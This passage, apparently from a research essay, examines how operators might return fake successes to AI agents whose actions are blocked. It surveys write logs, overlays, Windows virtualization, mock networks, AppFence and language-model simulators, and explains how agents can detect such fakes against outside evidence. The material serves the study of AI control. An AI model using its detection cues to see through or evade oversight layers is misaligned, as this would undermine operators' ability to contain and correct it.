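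Those programs ignored a real error. A fake success would cause the same failure even in a program that checks for errors, because the check would pass. For example, an agent might make a file readable only by its owner and then write a password into it. If the layer fakes the permission change but allows the write, it exposes the password. Openly refusing the change would have given the agent a reason to stop before writing the password.

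Returning the wrong error can also cause endless retries. Garfinkel describes a monitoring interface in the Solaris operating system that could return only one error for a denied call, "interrupted". Some programs handled that error by trying again, so they repeated the call forever. An agent might also keep retrying if it receives a vague timeout instead of a refusal.

### A log of claimed writes

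The easiest remedy is to have the interception layer record every write it fakes and check that record before each later reply. Rinard and colleagues built a version of this for memory. Their program stored the value of an invalid write in a table instead of discarding it, then returned that value for later reads of the same location. In the timeout example, the layer would store the new line, the claimed time of the change and the resulting size. It could then answer a direct read with 60 and report "old text not found" if the agent repeated the edit.

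Keeping such a record accurate is difficult, as the Janus builders discovered when they recorded the type of each network socket, a connection point that a program opens and refers to by number. Their policy allowed a program to attach a socket to port 80 only if it used the protocol TCP, and not if it used the protocol UDP. A program could defeat the record in four steps:

1. It opened a UDP socket with the number 6 and a TCP socket with the number 7, and Janus recorded both types.
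2. It closed socket 7.
3. It used a call named `dup2` to make 7 a second name for the UDP socket. Janus didn't update its record.
4. It asked to attach socket 7 to port 80. Janus found "TCP" in its record and allowed the request.

Programmers with long Unix experience had written that code, and several other people read it, but nobody found the fault until a rewrite some years later. A record of faked file writes could go out of date just as easily if the agent renames the settings file or opens it through a symbolic link, a second name that points to the same file. Janus also made mistakes in working out which file a path referred to, and its builders eventually used the operating system's own code for this.

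Garfinkel generally advises asking the operating system for its current state instead of keeping a separate copy. An operator can't follow that advice for a faked write, because the operating system would return 30.

A log also covers only the replies that the layer can rewrite. If the agent runs a script that adds up all the timeouts on the machine, the script reads the unchanged 30 from the disk and prints a total that is 30 too low. To correct the total, the layer would have to work out what the script does. Garfinkel also warns about helper programs, such as a Unix service that looks up entries in the system's user list for other programs. A sandbox that guards only direct access to the list would miss lookups made through that service. In the timeout example, the status command of the service being configured might display the timeout it loaded at startup.

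### A private overlay

An overlay solves the script problem by putting the new value where programs will read it. When the agent changes the settings file, the system copies the original into a private layer and changes the copy. Later reads take the file from the private layer if it is there, and otherwise from the original. When the agent deletes a file, the system keeps the original and adds a deletion marker to the private layer, which hides the file from reads and folder listings.

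Every program that the agent starts inside the overlay now reads 60. The size, modification time, checksum and list of changes are correct because they come from a real file. Repeated commands also return the right results. At this point the system is doing what staged execution does, and the operator could tell the agent that its writes are staged.

Programs outside the overlay still read the original file. If the service runs there, as it would if the operating system starts it in the background, a restart will load 30 again. The private copy can also become outdated. When a colleague changes another line of the real file, the agent doesn't see the change, because the overlay returns the agent's copy of the whole file.

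### File virtualization in Windows

Windows Vista used an overlay of this kind to keep legitimate older programs working. Earlier versions of Windows encouraged people to work with administrator rights, and many programs stored their settings in protected system folders. Vista ran most programs without those rights, so these older programs would have failed. Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* that when such a program tries to create `Application.ini` in the main Windows folder, Windows puts the file in a private folder named `VirtualStore` and reports success. When the program later reads the file, Windows looks in the private folder first. According to the patent application *Delayed file virtualization*, Windows makes the private copy only when the program is about to write, so a program that opens a file without writing to it still sees the shared version.

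Russinovich demonstrates the main leak with a command prompt. The prompt can't create a file in the Windows folder with redirection off. When he turns redirection on, the prompt appears to create the file, but it can't find the file after he turns redirection off again.

Users could encounter the same contradiction without changing any setting. In OSR's *luafv.sys question*, a thread on a forum for Windows driver developers, the command `type` displayed the private version of a file, but `more`, typed into the same window, didn't. This happened because `type` is part of the command prompt, which had redirection on, while `more` is a separate program that Windows excluded from redirection. In another OSR thread, a developer's driver found a redirected file in a folder listing but got "file not found" when it tried to open the file.

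Windows deliberately limited redirection to 32-bit programs that ran without administrator rights and didn't declare that they were written for Vista. According to Microsoft's *Windows Vista File and Registry Virtualisation*, it also required a person to have logged on interactively, which excluded background services. Microsoft's *Registry Virtualization in Windows Vista* explains that, as a result, services always read and write the shared version of the registry, the central database of Windows settings. An old program could therefore save a setting and read it back correctly without affecting the service that was meant to use it.

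Microsoft also chose not to redirect writes to executable files, so a program without administrator rights failed when it tried to update itself. Russinovich explains that a redirected update would have created a private version of the program, which an administrator updating the machine for everyone couldn't see. Microsoft accepted that drawback for ordinary data files. Its *Determine How to Fix Applications That Are Not Windows 7 Compliant* notes that each user of a redirected program gets a separate copy of the file.

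People who didn't know about the redirection concluded that their files had vanished. Raymond Chen (2015), in *I saved some files into the Program Files directory*, answers a customer who had saved files in a protected folder and couldn't find them there. Gogh (2023), in *How to eliminate the virtualstore "definitive redirection" for my legit file*, reports the reverse problem, in which an old program kept using a private copy of its log and ignored the real file, even after Gogh deleted and recreated it. Internet Explorer had a similar mechanism. In Microsoft's *The Case of the Phantom Desktop Files*, Russinovich's wife saw photographs in the browser's file window that were missing from her desktop, and he found them with a tool that records file operations.

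Such a tool exposes the redirection. In Microsoft's programming exercise *Exploring User Account Control Virtualization*, the tool shows the original request with the result "REPARSE", followed by a successful write to the private folder. The student then turns redirection off, gets "access denied" and changes the program to save its data somewhere it has permission to write. With redirection on, the program had run without this change. Chen writes that the number of programs needing redirection had fallen significantly by 2015.

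Windows could keep many old programs running this way because a program that reads only its own settings usually works even if nothing else can see them. An agent is more likely to detect the fake write, since in one task it may edit a file with one program, search it with another and test the result with a third. To keep the results consistent, the operator has to run all of these programs inside the same private view of the files.

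### A full copy

The most thorough remedy is to copy the whole machine, including the service, the version-control history and the programs that start the service. The agent changes the file and restarts the service in the copy, and slow connections there then stay open for 60 seconds. All five checks agree because the agent is using a real system. Later writes that depended on the change, such as the new proxy setting, are also in the copy if the proxy runs on the same machine.

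Where possible, Garfinkel prefers giving a program its own copy of a resource to denying it access, because the program can then run normally. One of his examples is fakeroot, which lets people without administrator rights prepare software packages by simulating those rights. This method works when the program needs the resource only for its own purposes. But the agent in the timeout example is supposed to repair a service that other people use, and changing a private copy doesn't help them.

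A copy also begins to differ from the original as soon as the operator makes it. Customers still connect to the original, so the service's access log in the copy stops growing, and colleagues' edits don't reach the copy. The operator can feed in recorded traffic and updates, but this takes more work as the number of systems grows. To keep the agent's permitted work later, somebody has to separate it from everything that assumed a timeout of 60. A monitoring service on another company's machines will also still record connections that drop after 30 seconds.

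## Faked network replies and checks against outside evidence

An operator can copy a machine but usually can't copy the outside services it uses. When an agent uploads a document, sends a message or places an order, the lasting record of that action sits in a database that somebody else runs. If the operator blocks the request and invents a reply, that database will have no record of the action.

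### The parts of a network reply

If the agent calls an upload tool, the interception layer can answer with a line of text, as it did in the timeout example. The agent may instead run an ordinary program that contacts the service itself. That program expects several things in order, and it stops with an error if one is missing:

1. The program looks up the service's name and receives a numerical address.
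2. It opens a connection, which some machine at that address has to accept.
3. If the connection is encrypted, the server presents a certificate, a file that links the service's name to an encryption key. The program checks that the certificate covers the right name and that an authority it trusts has signed it.
4. The program sends its request and receives a status code, such as 201 for "created", along with the date and other details.
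5. The body of the reply describes the result, often with an identifier that the service has assigned to the new record.

An operator who controls the agent's machine can prepare most of a faked network reply in advance. They can direct every domain name to their own server and add their own certificate authority to the machine's trusted list, although some programs accept only one particular certificate. An identifier in the reply is harder to fake, because the agent can use it in later requests.

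### A blocked upload

Suppose an agent has to send a 40-megabyte inspection report to a client's document service. A rule blocks the upload, and the layer replies with status 201 and the made-up record number 48213.

| Next step | After a real upload | After one fake reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch record 48213 | The report | "Not found", or somebody else's document |
| List all records | The report is there, and the total has risen by one | No report, and the old total |
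| Wait for a confirmation email | A message from the service within minutes | Nothing |

Somebody else's document can appear because many services number their records in sequence. The service may have used 48213 last month, or it may give it to another upload an hour later.

The layer can fix the first row by keeping the report and returning it whenever the agent asks for 48213. It also has to invent whatever the service would have added, such as a page count, an upload time or a preview image.

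The list is harder to fake because other people keep changing it. The layer has to fetch the real list, insert the false record and raise the total. If the service shows 50 records per page with the newest first, the extra record pushes one real record from each page to the next, so the layer has to rewrite every page.

The confirmation arrives by email, and a layer that intercepts web requests doesn't handle email. To fake it, the operator would have to write a plausible message and put it in the agent's mailbox. If the agent's user reads the same mailbox, the message will deceive the user too.

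### Tools that answer every request

Malware analysts have long faked network services to study hostile programs. They run a suspicious program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can reset afterwards. Keeping the machine offline is safest, but Netresec's *Installing a Fake Internet with INetSim and PolarProxy* explains that analysts also need to see the program's network traffic. Many hostile programs do little until they download more code or receive instructions.

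SourceForge's *FakeNet* describes a tool that redirects all traffic leaving a Windows machine back to the same machine, where mock services answer it. The tool is meant to keep malicious code running so that an analyst can watch it. Its successor, FakeNet-NG, can redirect all or only some traffic, according to gHacks' *Fakenet*. The malware-analysis toolkit REMnux includes FakeNet-NG alongside INetSim, which simulates about a dozen common services.

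Most of INetSim's replies don't depend on what the program did earlier. Ubuntu's *inetsim.conf*, the manual for its settings, describes how the main services work:

- Name lookups return one default address, except for names that the analyst has listed separately.
- The web server chooses a stock file by the path or file extension in the request.
- The mail service fills a mailbox with a random selection of sample messages, and can rebuild it after a period without use.
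- All services can share a fake clock. Help Net Security's *Analyze the network behavior of unknown malware samples* explains that this helps analysts study malware that acts on particular dates.

The shared clock keeps the time server and the web server in agreement. The other settings would work badly in the upload example, where a request for record 48213 would return a stock file and an agent waiting for a confirmation would find unrelated sample mail, possibly a different selection each time it checked. Sikorski (2014) writes in *Counterfeiting The Pipes With FakeNet 2.0* that INetSim "serves up what it can". That is often enough for an analyst who wants to see which addresses a program contacts and what it requests.

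A faked reply isn't enough when the program needs something that only its controller has. The security company LevelBlue describes Gamut, which sends spam from infected machines. Gamut first makes a test connection to two outside mail services and reports the result to its control server. If the test fails, it sleeps for 12 hours. A mock mail service could make the test succeed, but Gamut then asks the control server for a message template and a list of addresses, which the analyst doesn't have. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues argue in *GQ* that measuring such systems depends on letting the programs communicate with other machines across the internet, under containment that prevents harm.

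A fake failure sometimes reveals more than a fake success. ANY.RUN, which sells an analysis service, describes a document that installs the malware Emotet and contained at least 15 web addresses for downloading the main program. ANY.RUN's mock network answered each request with "404" (file not found), so the document tried every address in turn. If the first download had appeared to succeed, the document probably wouldn't have tried the others.

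False failures can also be easier to sustain when the sender holds the relevant record. *B@bel* explains that spammers learn from a mail server's replies whether recipients exist, and use this to remove dead addresses from their lists. *Master of Puppets* (2015) summarizes a proposal by Stringhini and colleagues that mail servers send false replies to the spam programs they detect, so that spammers delete working addresses. A mail server's owner controls its replies about its own mailboxes, and can give the same false answer every time. The operator in the upload example does not control the client's service in this way.

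### The WannaCry domain check

Some requests on the real internet fail, so a network that answers all of them looks different from a real one. The ransomware WannaCry, which spread in May 2017, behaved differently on the two kinds of network. Before encrypting a victim's files and demanding payment, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. It encrypted the files only if the connection failed, and otherwise exited. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is a first-hand account by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who registered the address to track infections and then learned that doing so had stopped new infections by that version.

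Hutchins confirmed this with two runs. With the address live, the sample did nothing. He then changed a file on his test machine so that the connection failed, and the sample encrypted the machine.

Nobody has established why the check was there. Hutchins believes it was a badly designed attempt to detect analysis environments. Some of these environments answer every name lookup with their own address, so an unregistered name appears to exist. He cites the malware Necurs, which looks up five random names and exits if all five return the same address. WannaCry used a single fixed name, so if he is right, his registration of that name made every infected machine look like an analysis environment.

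Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither this explanation nor a rival one satisfactory. The rival explanation is that the makers wanted a way to stop the program if it spread out of control. Researchers routinely register the addresses that malware contacts, so the makers should have expected somebody to claim theirs quickly. There were also better ways to achieve either purpose. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports a later sample with the same check and a different address, which fits either explanation.

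Whatever its makers intended, WannaCry would have exited without encrypting anything on a mock network that answered every request. The mock services would have prevented the behavior that the analyst set them up to observe.

A mock network that accepts everything can also mislead an honest agent. If the agent mistypes the name of the document service, a real network returns an error and the agent corrects the name. The mock confirms the upload, and the mistake stays in the agent's work. To return errors where a real network would, the mock would need information about which names exist, which pages are missing and which passwords are wrong, and other organizations hold most of that information.

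### Telling phone apps that their data had gone out

*These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For* (Hornyack, Han and colleagues, 2011) compares a limited kind of fake success with open refusal. Its system, AppFence, is a modified version of Android. It tracks private data, such as contacts and location, as an app processes them, and drops any message that would carry them to a forbidden destination. In covert mode, AppFence reports the message as sent. In overt mode, it imitates airplane mode, so the app receives a timeout error, then another error on its next attempt to send, and "network unreachable" if it tries to open a new connection.

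The researchers tested 50 popular apps that asked for many permissions. They favored apps that sent private data, which made problems more likely. For each app, they wrote a script of about 24 user actions, took a screenshot after every action and compared the screenshots with those from an unmodified run. They also tested a third method, called shadowing, which gives the app false data and lets its messages go out normally.

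| What AppFence did | No side effect | Only ads missing | Less functional | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked private data to all destinations, covert | 16 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Blocked private data to all destinations, overt | 16 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Blocked private data to advertising and analytics servers, covert | 45 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocked private data to advertising and analytics servers, overt | 45 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
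| Blocked all messages to those servers, covert | 19 | 29 | 0 | 2 |
| Blocked all messages to those servers, overt | 18 | 26 | 1 | 5 |
| Supplied false data (shadowing) | 28 | 0 | 14 | 8 |

Hornyack and colleagues describe the differences between covert and overt blocking as negligible. Even the largest gap, two broken apps versus five, is small for a sample of 50.

The likely reason is that covert mode faked only the sending. No server received the message, so none replied, and some apps waited indefinitely for an answer. In overt mode, some apps treated the error as a sign that the phone had no network. One app stopped using the network entirely after a single failed connection to an advertising server. The experiment doesn't show how the apps would have behaved if AppFence had also faked the server's reply.

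Shadowing broke fewer apps than blocking private data to all destinations, because the real server still answered. To shadow the phone's identification number, AppFence computed a false number with the usual 15 digits from the real one, the app's name and a secret value. The same app therefore always received the same number, and AppFence didn't have to store it. No app broke when it received a false number, whereas nine broke when AppFence covertly blocked messages containing the real one. Even so, six games could no longer load a player's shared high-score profile, because an outside company had filed the profile under the real number.

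33 of the 50 apps would have run without side effects if each had used the method that suited it best. In the other 17, the user wanted something that required sending private data off the phone, such as sharing a location with friends. The inspection report raises the same problem, because the client won't receive it whatever reply the agent gets.

The tests averaged three and a half minutes per app, and the screenshots came from the sending phone. Hornyack and colleagues also left out five apps that they couldn't test on a single phone, including Bump, which needs two. When an app connects two people, the person on the other phone might notice that nothing had arrived.

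### Evidence that other people hold

A real upload would have left traces outside the document service. The office router would have logged 40 megabytes of outgoing data, and the client's backup program would have copied the new document overnight. These records exist for other purposes, but they contradict the faked reply because the operator didn't change what happened on the network or in the database.

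A second agent can expose the contradiction by accident. Suppose the first agent passes record number 48213 to an agent that works for the client. The client's agent asks the service for the record and gets "not found". The two agents may then take many steps checking account names and permissions. An operator can put its own agents behind one layer with a shared log of false claims, but it doesn't control the client's agent.

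The client may also write on Friday to ask where the report is. The operator could intercept the email, but that would mean hiding a real person's message to protect the faked reply. If the email gets through, the agent will probably answer in good faith that it uploaded the report on Monday, and give the record number as proof.

Hornyack and colleagues point out that an app's own server could similarly report which messages had arrived. AppFence could delete data on the phone but couldn't change the server's record of what it had received.

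Elapsed time is another source of evidence. Over a connection that carries 10 megabits per second, a 40-megabyte upload takes at least 32 seconds. A success reply after half a second would require a connection 64 times as fast. A missing confirmation also becomes stronger evidence as time passes. If confirmation usually takes two minutes, a ten-minute wait could mean a slow queue, but a two-day wait needs another explanation.

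The model can estimate elapsed time only from the timestamps and durations its tools print. If they print none, it can't distinguish an instant reply from a slow one.

### Compatibility and transparency

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Compatibility is Not Transparency*, explain why repairing such contradictions one at a time doesn't work against a determined investigator. Their subject is the virtual machine monitor, the software that runs virtual machines on physical hardware. A monitor is compatible if ordinary software runs correctly on it. It is transparent if even a program built to look for differences can't distinguish the virtual machine from a physical one. People tend to assume that a compatible and fast monitor is nearly transparent. Garfinkel and colleagues argue that transparency is infeasible, and they identify differences of three kinds:

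- Logical differences are mismatches in how the hardware presents itself. VMware's monitor always imitated the same 1990s Intel circuit board, so a virtual machine could appear to combine that board with two much newer AMD processors and 8 gigabytes of memory.
- Resource differences arise because the monitor uses part of the machine. It takes up space in the processor's caches, for example, and leaves less for other programs.
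- Timing differences arise because virtual operations take different amounts of time from physical ones. Some are slower, and some are faster. Reading a device's status might take 100 processor cycles on a physical machine and a single cycle on a virtual one.

Developers leave these differences in place because they affect almost no software, and removing them would slow the monitor. A monitor could hide its delays by slowing the virtual machine's clock, but that clock falls further behind outside clocks the more time the monitor spends imitating the hardware. Any message from outside can serve as a clock. Simulating every processor cycle accurately slowed programs about 25,000-fold, so one second of work took nearly seven hours. Even then, a single operation outside the simulation would reveal the simulation.

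Faking the upload raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The layer can wait 32 seconds before it replies, but the router's log will show no traffic during that time. If the operator generates the missing traffic by sending 40 megabytes to their own server, the log will show the wrong destination. Each fix makes the fake consistent with one source of evidence but adds a new fact that the other sources have to match.

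The argument assumes a dedicated adversary, which most programs are not. Garfinkel and colleagues themselves considered worries about detection largely unwarranted for people who use virtual machines to monitor malware. They expected virtual machines to become so common in company data centers that malware that avoided them would lose many valuable targets.

That reassurance applies only partly to fake success. A virtual machine really carries out operations such as saving a file, whereas a faked upload never happens. An agent that can't find record 48213 therefore has good reason to think its report didn't arrive. Recognizing a virtual machine would give it no evidence either way. Odd details about the environment are weaker evidence than a missing record, because real systems have many faults and agents have sometimes mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

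Many programs and agents never check whether a reply is real. AppFence used crude false data, such as an empty contact list and one fixed location, because apps at the time didn't check for fakes. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents rarely repeated a call more than once after it returned damaged data. A single fake reply might therefore go undetected in a short task that never uses the document service again. But some tasks require the agent to check. For example, if the user asks for a working link to the uploaded report, the agent has to open the record to make sure the link works.

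## Replies invented by a language model

After a faked upload, an agent may ask for the report's page count, request a preview or search the client's archive by date. Nobody can write a rule for every such request. A simulator model can answer them all in the right format, because it writes a reply the real tool could plausibly have given. But its replies are hard to keep consistent with one another and with the real service.

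### How a simulator writes a reply

At each step the simulator receives a description of the tool or environment, the history of earlier calls and replies, and the new call. It writes a text, which the interception layer returns as the tool's output. Researchers often call such a model a language world model. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, express the process as

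`reply ~ p(reply | description, history, call)`

The symbol ~ means that the model draws the reply from a probability distribution. The model produces likely text and doesn't look anything up, so it may answer the same question differently the second time unless the first answer is still in the history.

The history also omits the effects of many commands. When an agent deletes `report.txt` in a terminal, the terminal prints nothing. If the agent tries to open the file 20 commands later, the simulator should return a missing-file error. The history doesn't state that the file is gone, so the model has to infer it from the deletion command each time it matters. After a dozen edits to the settings file, the model would have to reconstruct the current contents from all the edits.

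### Giving the simulator a record of state

Developers can reduce this burden by storing the state separately. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* lets several simulated tools share state, so a tool that looks up a booking can take account of the one that created it. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, describe a more explicit version, which the payment company PayPal built to generate training conversations for agents:

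1. A scenario file supplies the starting facts, such as account balances and past transactions.
2. When the agent calls a tool, a language model receives the current facts, the call and instructions for that tool, and writes the reply.
3. Another language model receives the old facts, the call and the reply, and writes the updated facts.
4. The next call uses the updated facts.

Step 3 treats the backend as the source of truth. A fact may enter the record only if the scenario contained it or a tool with write permission created it, so a search for a transaction that isn't in the record should return an error. Khedar and colleagues claim that this rule eliminates the most common kind of invented result "by construction". But the rule is an instruction in the two models' prompts, and no program checks that they follow it.

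Their main evidence is an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding tool-call hallucination, across 49,331 conversations. Another language model, acting as judge, read each transcript and the expected final state, then rated whether the agent had invented calls, parameters or results. Because this criterion covers only the agent, an agent could have scored well by accurately reporting a transaction that the simulator had invented. The judge also had no real payment system to compare the simulator's replies with.

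An operator could use the same design to fake a success by recording the blocked change as though it had happened. Every later reply would then draw on that record. This works only if the model that updates the record enters each change correctly.

### Correct replies with wrong state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability under favorable conditions, using 400 tool calls from 167 small programmed environments, such as a fund-management system and a phone login service. For each call, the model was given the environment's exact state before the call and the tool's source code, so it didn't have to remember anything or guess how the tool worked. It had to write the reply and list every change to the state. Liu and colleagues compared both with the result of running the code and accepted only exact matches.

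They tested seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Changes the call should make | Share of cases with the correct resulting state, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes mostly from repetitive operations. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar makes ten changes that all follow one pattern.

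Most of the models were much better at writing replies than at updating state. On the 50 calls that should have made five changes, GLM-5 gave the exact expected reply 45 times and the correct state once. As with a stub, an agent would see nothing wrong until a later call depended on a missing change, even though this system keeps a record.

Exact matching somewhat understates how well the models could fake replies. Among failures on calls with three or more changes, 23% to 28% involved a value that doesn't exist until the code runs, such as a clock reading. In one login check, Qwen3.5 identified all five changes but set a timestamp 34 seconds too late. An agent usually can't know the correct second, so a fake time only has to be plausible and stay the same in later replies.

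Missing records are easier to detect. Returning a piece of equipment, for example, should have updated four fields and added a log entry. Five of the six models whose attempts Liu and colleagues describe left out the log entry, so an agent that opened the log would find no record of the return.

Some models refused calls that the tool accepted. One call submitted three valid wildlife observations. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within one minute, although they were more than 11 days apart. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were ordinary values such as 38.75. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 accepted the observations but stored wrong values, and Claude's errors included the observers' identifiers and the times. In another case, the state showed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that somebody had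 already completed it.

The models probably relied on how such software usually behaves. Many task managers do refuse to complete a task twice, but nothing in the prompt's code would have rejected this call. An invented rejection would defeat the purpose of a fake success, because the operator wants the agent to believe the command worked. It could also lead an honest agent to look for a way around a rule that doesn't exist.

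Letting the models reason before answering helped little. On calls that changed the state, it raised DeepSeek's share of correct results from 10% to 19%, but GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen improved by less than three percentage points. Training helped more on the simpler calls. Liu and colleagues trained a small, four-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples from other environments. It got the state right in 80% of calls with one change and 40% of calls with four, better than any of the seven larger models, but in only 2% of calls with five.

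### A consistent fiction meets the real system

A simulator is internally consistent if its replies agree with one another, and faithful if they match what the real tool would have returned. Long and colleagues measured the difference with two text games: ALFWorld, where players do household tasks, and SciWorld, where they do simple science experiments. An agent attempted each task in the real game and then in a simulator, and the researchers replayed its simulator actions in the real game.

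They compared an ordinary prompted simulator with their own system, Trace2Env.

| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success inside the simulator | Success when replayed for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

One ALFWorld run shows how a 97% success rate could shrink to 3%. The agent had to place two tissue boxes on a coffee table. Holding the first box, it typed `put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1`. The real game uses `move` instead of `put`, so it returns "Nothing happens" for that command. The prompted simulator replied that the box was now on the table, and its later replies were consistent with that claim. The agent's hands were now free, so it picked up the other box, put it down with the same wrong command and received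 a success message. In the replay, the agent was still holding the first box and couldn't pick up the other, and neither box reached the table.

The agent couldn't have discovered the mistake by being careful, because every check would have gone to the same simulator, which had its earlier claim in its history. The real game keeps a separate state that the claim never changed, so the first real action that depended on the claim failed.

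The simulator accepted a command that had no effect and then kept replying as if it had worked, which is what an operator who fakes success wants, up to a point. The 3% figure therefore shows what happens to work that an agent builds on a fake response, not how many agents would detect the fake. Such work can fail even during the task if the operator simulates some tools and leaves others connected, as in the ADK example with the invented order number.

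Trace2Env did better because it used recordings of the real game. A language model first turns recordings of earlier interactions into a reference work, called a worldbook, containing the available commands, the kinds of state to track, rules that recur across recordings and the original replies. The worldbook for ALFWorld came from 40 successful games. During a simulation, another model uses the worldbook and a record of the current state to propose a reply and a list of state changes. The recordings included invalid commands, so when the agent sent one in the tissue-box task, the simulator replied "Nothing happens". The agent then checked what it was carrying, requested help, found the `move` command and finished the task with actions that also worked in the real game.

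Unlike PayPal's system, Trace2Env uses ordinary code to check the proposed changes. The code tests them on a copy of the record and rejects any that have the wrong type or break a known constraint. In the published experiments, however, the system kept the proposed reply even when it rejected a change, so an agent could still read about a change that the record didn't contain.

The experiments leave the value of the record uncertain. In a separate test, Long and colleagues had simulators predict single terminal replies, which a judge model scored out of 100. Removing the record of state lowered the score by 0.97 points, with a standard error of 0.78, so the difference may be chance. Adding recorded examples to a version that had only the lists of commands and state fields raised the score by 2.45 points. But the simulator received the real history before each prediction, so its mistakes couldn't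 build up. A record should matter more when the history consists of the simulator's own earlier replies.

For each terminal reply, the full system made five model calls, took 38 seconds and cost about 19 cents. The prompted simulator made one call, took 26 seconds and cost about 4 cents. A real terminal displays a short file almost instantly, so an agent whose tools print timestamps could see either delay.

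### Training a simulator on real interactions

Developers who have many recordings can train a simulator on them directly. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 40,000 recorded runs from each of three games (ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld) and 70,000 from WebShop, a simulated online store. They then had seven agents act inside the simulator and replayed the agents' actions in the real environments.

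| Environment | Average real success | Average replay success | Replay divided by real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 59.2% | 96% |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 41.1% | 91% |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 91.6% | 92% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 20.1% | 67% |

The last column shows what Li and colleagues call the consistency ratio. A ratio of 96% means that actions chosen inside the simulator completed nearly as many real tasks as actions chosen in the real game, not that 96% of the replies were correct. Errors that don't affect the outcome don't lower the ratio, but an agent looking for signs of a fake might notice them.

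The three games have fixed rules and a limited number of objects. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also received a full description of the starting state, which in ALFWorld can include what is inside closed drawers. An operator simulating a company's servers would need a similar description of every file and account the agent might examine.

WebShop is more open because a search can return many different products. A simulator that invents the results may lead the agent to choose a product the real store doesn't sell. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The simulator could continue a shopping session accurately, but it couldn't predict which products the store stocked.

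Unfamiliar behavior also caused errors. The training runs all came from GPT-4o. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini acted inside the simulator, the ratio was 70% in SciWorld and 16% in WebShop. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, replacing some of the GPT-4o runs with runs from other agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 49% to 81%. An attacker's odd commands would probably also fall outside a simulator's training data, and the operator can't record those commands in advance.

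### What a simulator cannot predict

Some replies depend on facts that a language model cannot learn in training. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators as a safety check, where an agent previews a command before running it for real. An attacker could defeat this check with a script that looks harmless in the preview but does damage on the real machine.

The researchers tested two specialized simulators, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. Qwen-AgentWorld, published in June 2026, has 35 billion parameters and covers seven kinds of environment, from terminals to graphical interfaces. The researchers used a free language model to write 700 short scripts meant to be hard to predict, 100 in each of seven categories. They ran each script in a sandbox for up to 30 seconds and counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the script's output.

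| Category | Example | Wrong output, Qwen-AgentWorld | Wrong output, Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| External environment | Report the state of a network interface | 95% | 89% |
| Non-determinism | Read from three programs racing to write | 69% | 91% |
| Missing knowledge | Use an option that only newer software has | 59% | 91% |
| Computability | Run a function that takes hours | 52% | 69% |
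| Token count | Print a word a million times | 75% | 84% |
| Misleading code | Run a faulty version of a familiar search method | 9% | 69% |
| Prompt injection | Ignore instructions hidden in comments | 4% | 45% |

Imgrund and colleagues regard the problems in the first four rows as fundamental:

- **External environment.** The script asks about something outside itself. Both simulators reported that the network interface `eth0` was up, as it would be on a typical machine. The sandbox had no such interface.
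- **Non-determinism.** The result varies between runs. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted that the three racing programs would write in the order in which they appeared in the script, but in the sandbox they wrote in another order.
- **Missing knowledge.** The simulator doesn't know the exact configuration. Both models knew a recently added option of the command `du`, but the sandbox ran an older version that rejected it.
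- **Computability.** No method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, and for some programs the only way to learn the running time is to run them. Qwen-AgentWorld gave the correct value of a function whose script hadn't finished after an hour, presumably because it had seen the value in training. Both simulators underestimated running times in 95% of cases.

Better training could reduce the other three. Qwen-AgentWorld already does well on misleading code and hidden instructions, but it still fails on long outputs. When asked to simulate a million repetitions of "hello", it wrote 18,380.

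These rates come from scripts designed to cause failures, so they are of little use for judging everyday commands. They also measure faithfulness, but an unfaithful reply can often go undetected. If three programs race to write a letter each, any order is plausible. An invented network interface causes no trouble unless the agent has seen the real list of interfaces or later sees a different invented one. A checksum is harder to fake because each file has only one correct value. A simulator that writes the value without running the calculation will probably get it wrong, and an agent that knows the right value from elsewhere will notice.

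Both simulators also leaned toward success. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, for 97% of scripts that ended normally but only 31% of those that ended in an error, though there were just 13 of the latter. A simulator with this tendency would report success even when an honest agent made a mistake, as mock networks that answer every request do. The invented rejections in EnvSimBench show that models given a tool's code can also make the opposite error.

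Qwen-AgentWorld got 48% of outputs correct overall on these scripts, compared with 23% for the other simulator. The researchers knew of no other publicly available specialized simulators. Even strong general models make many errors on more ordinary interactions. Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentWorldBench, a benchmark from the makers of Qwen-AgentWorld. Its replies for terminals, software projects, Android phones and websites scored between 54 and 66 out of 100 with the standard prompt, and between 60 and 71 with Trace2Env.

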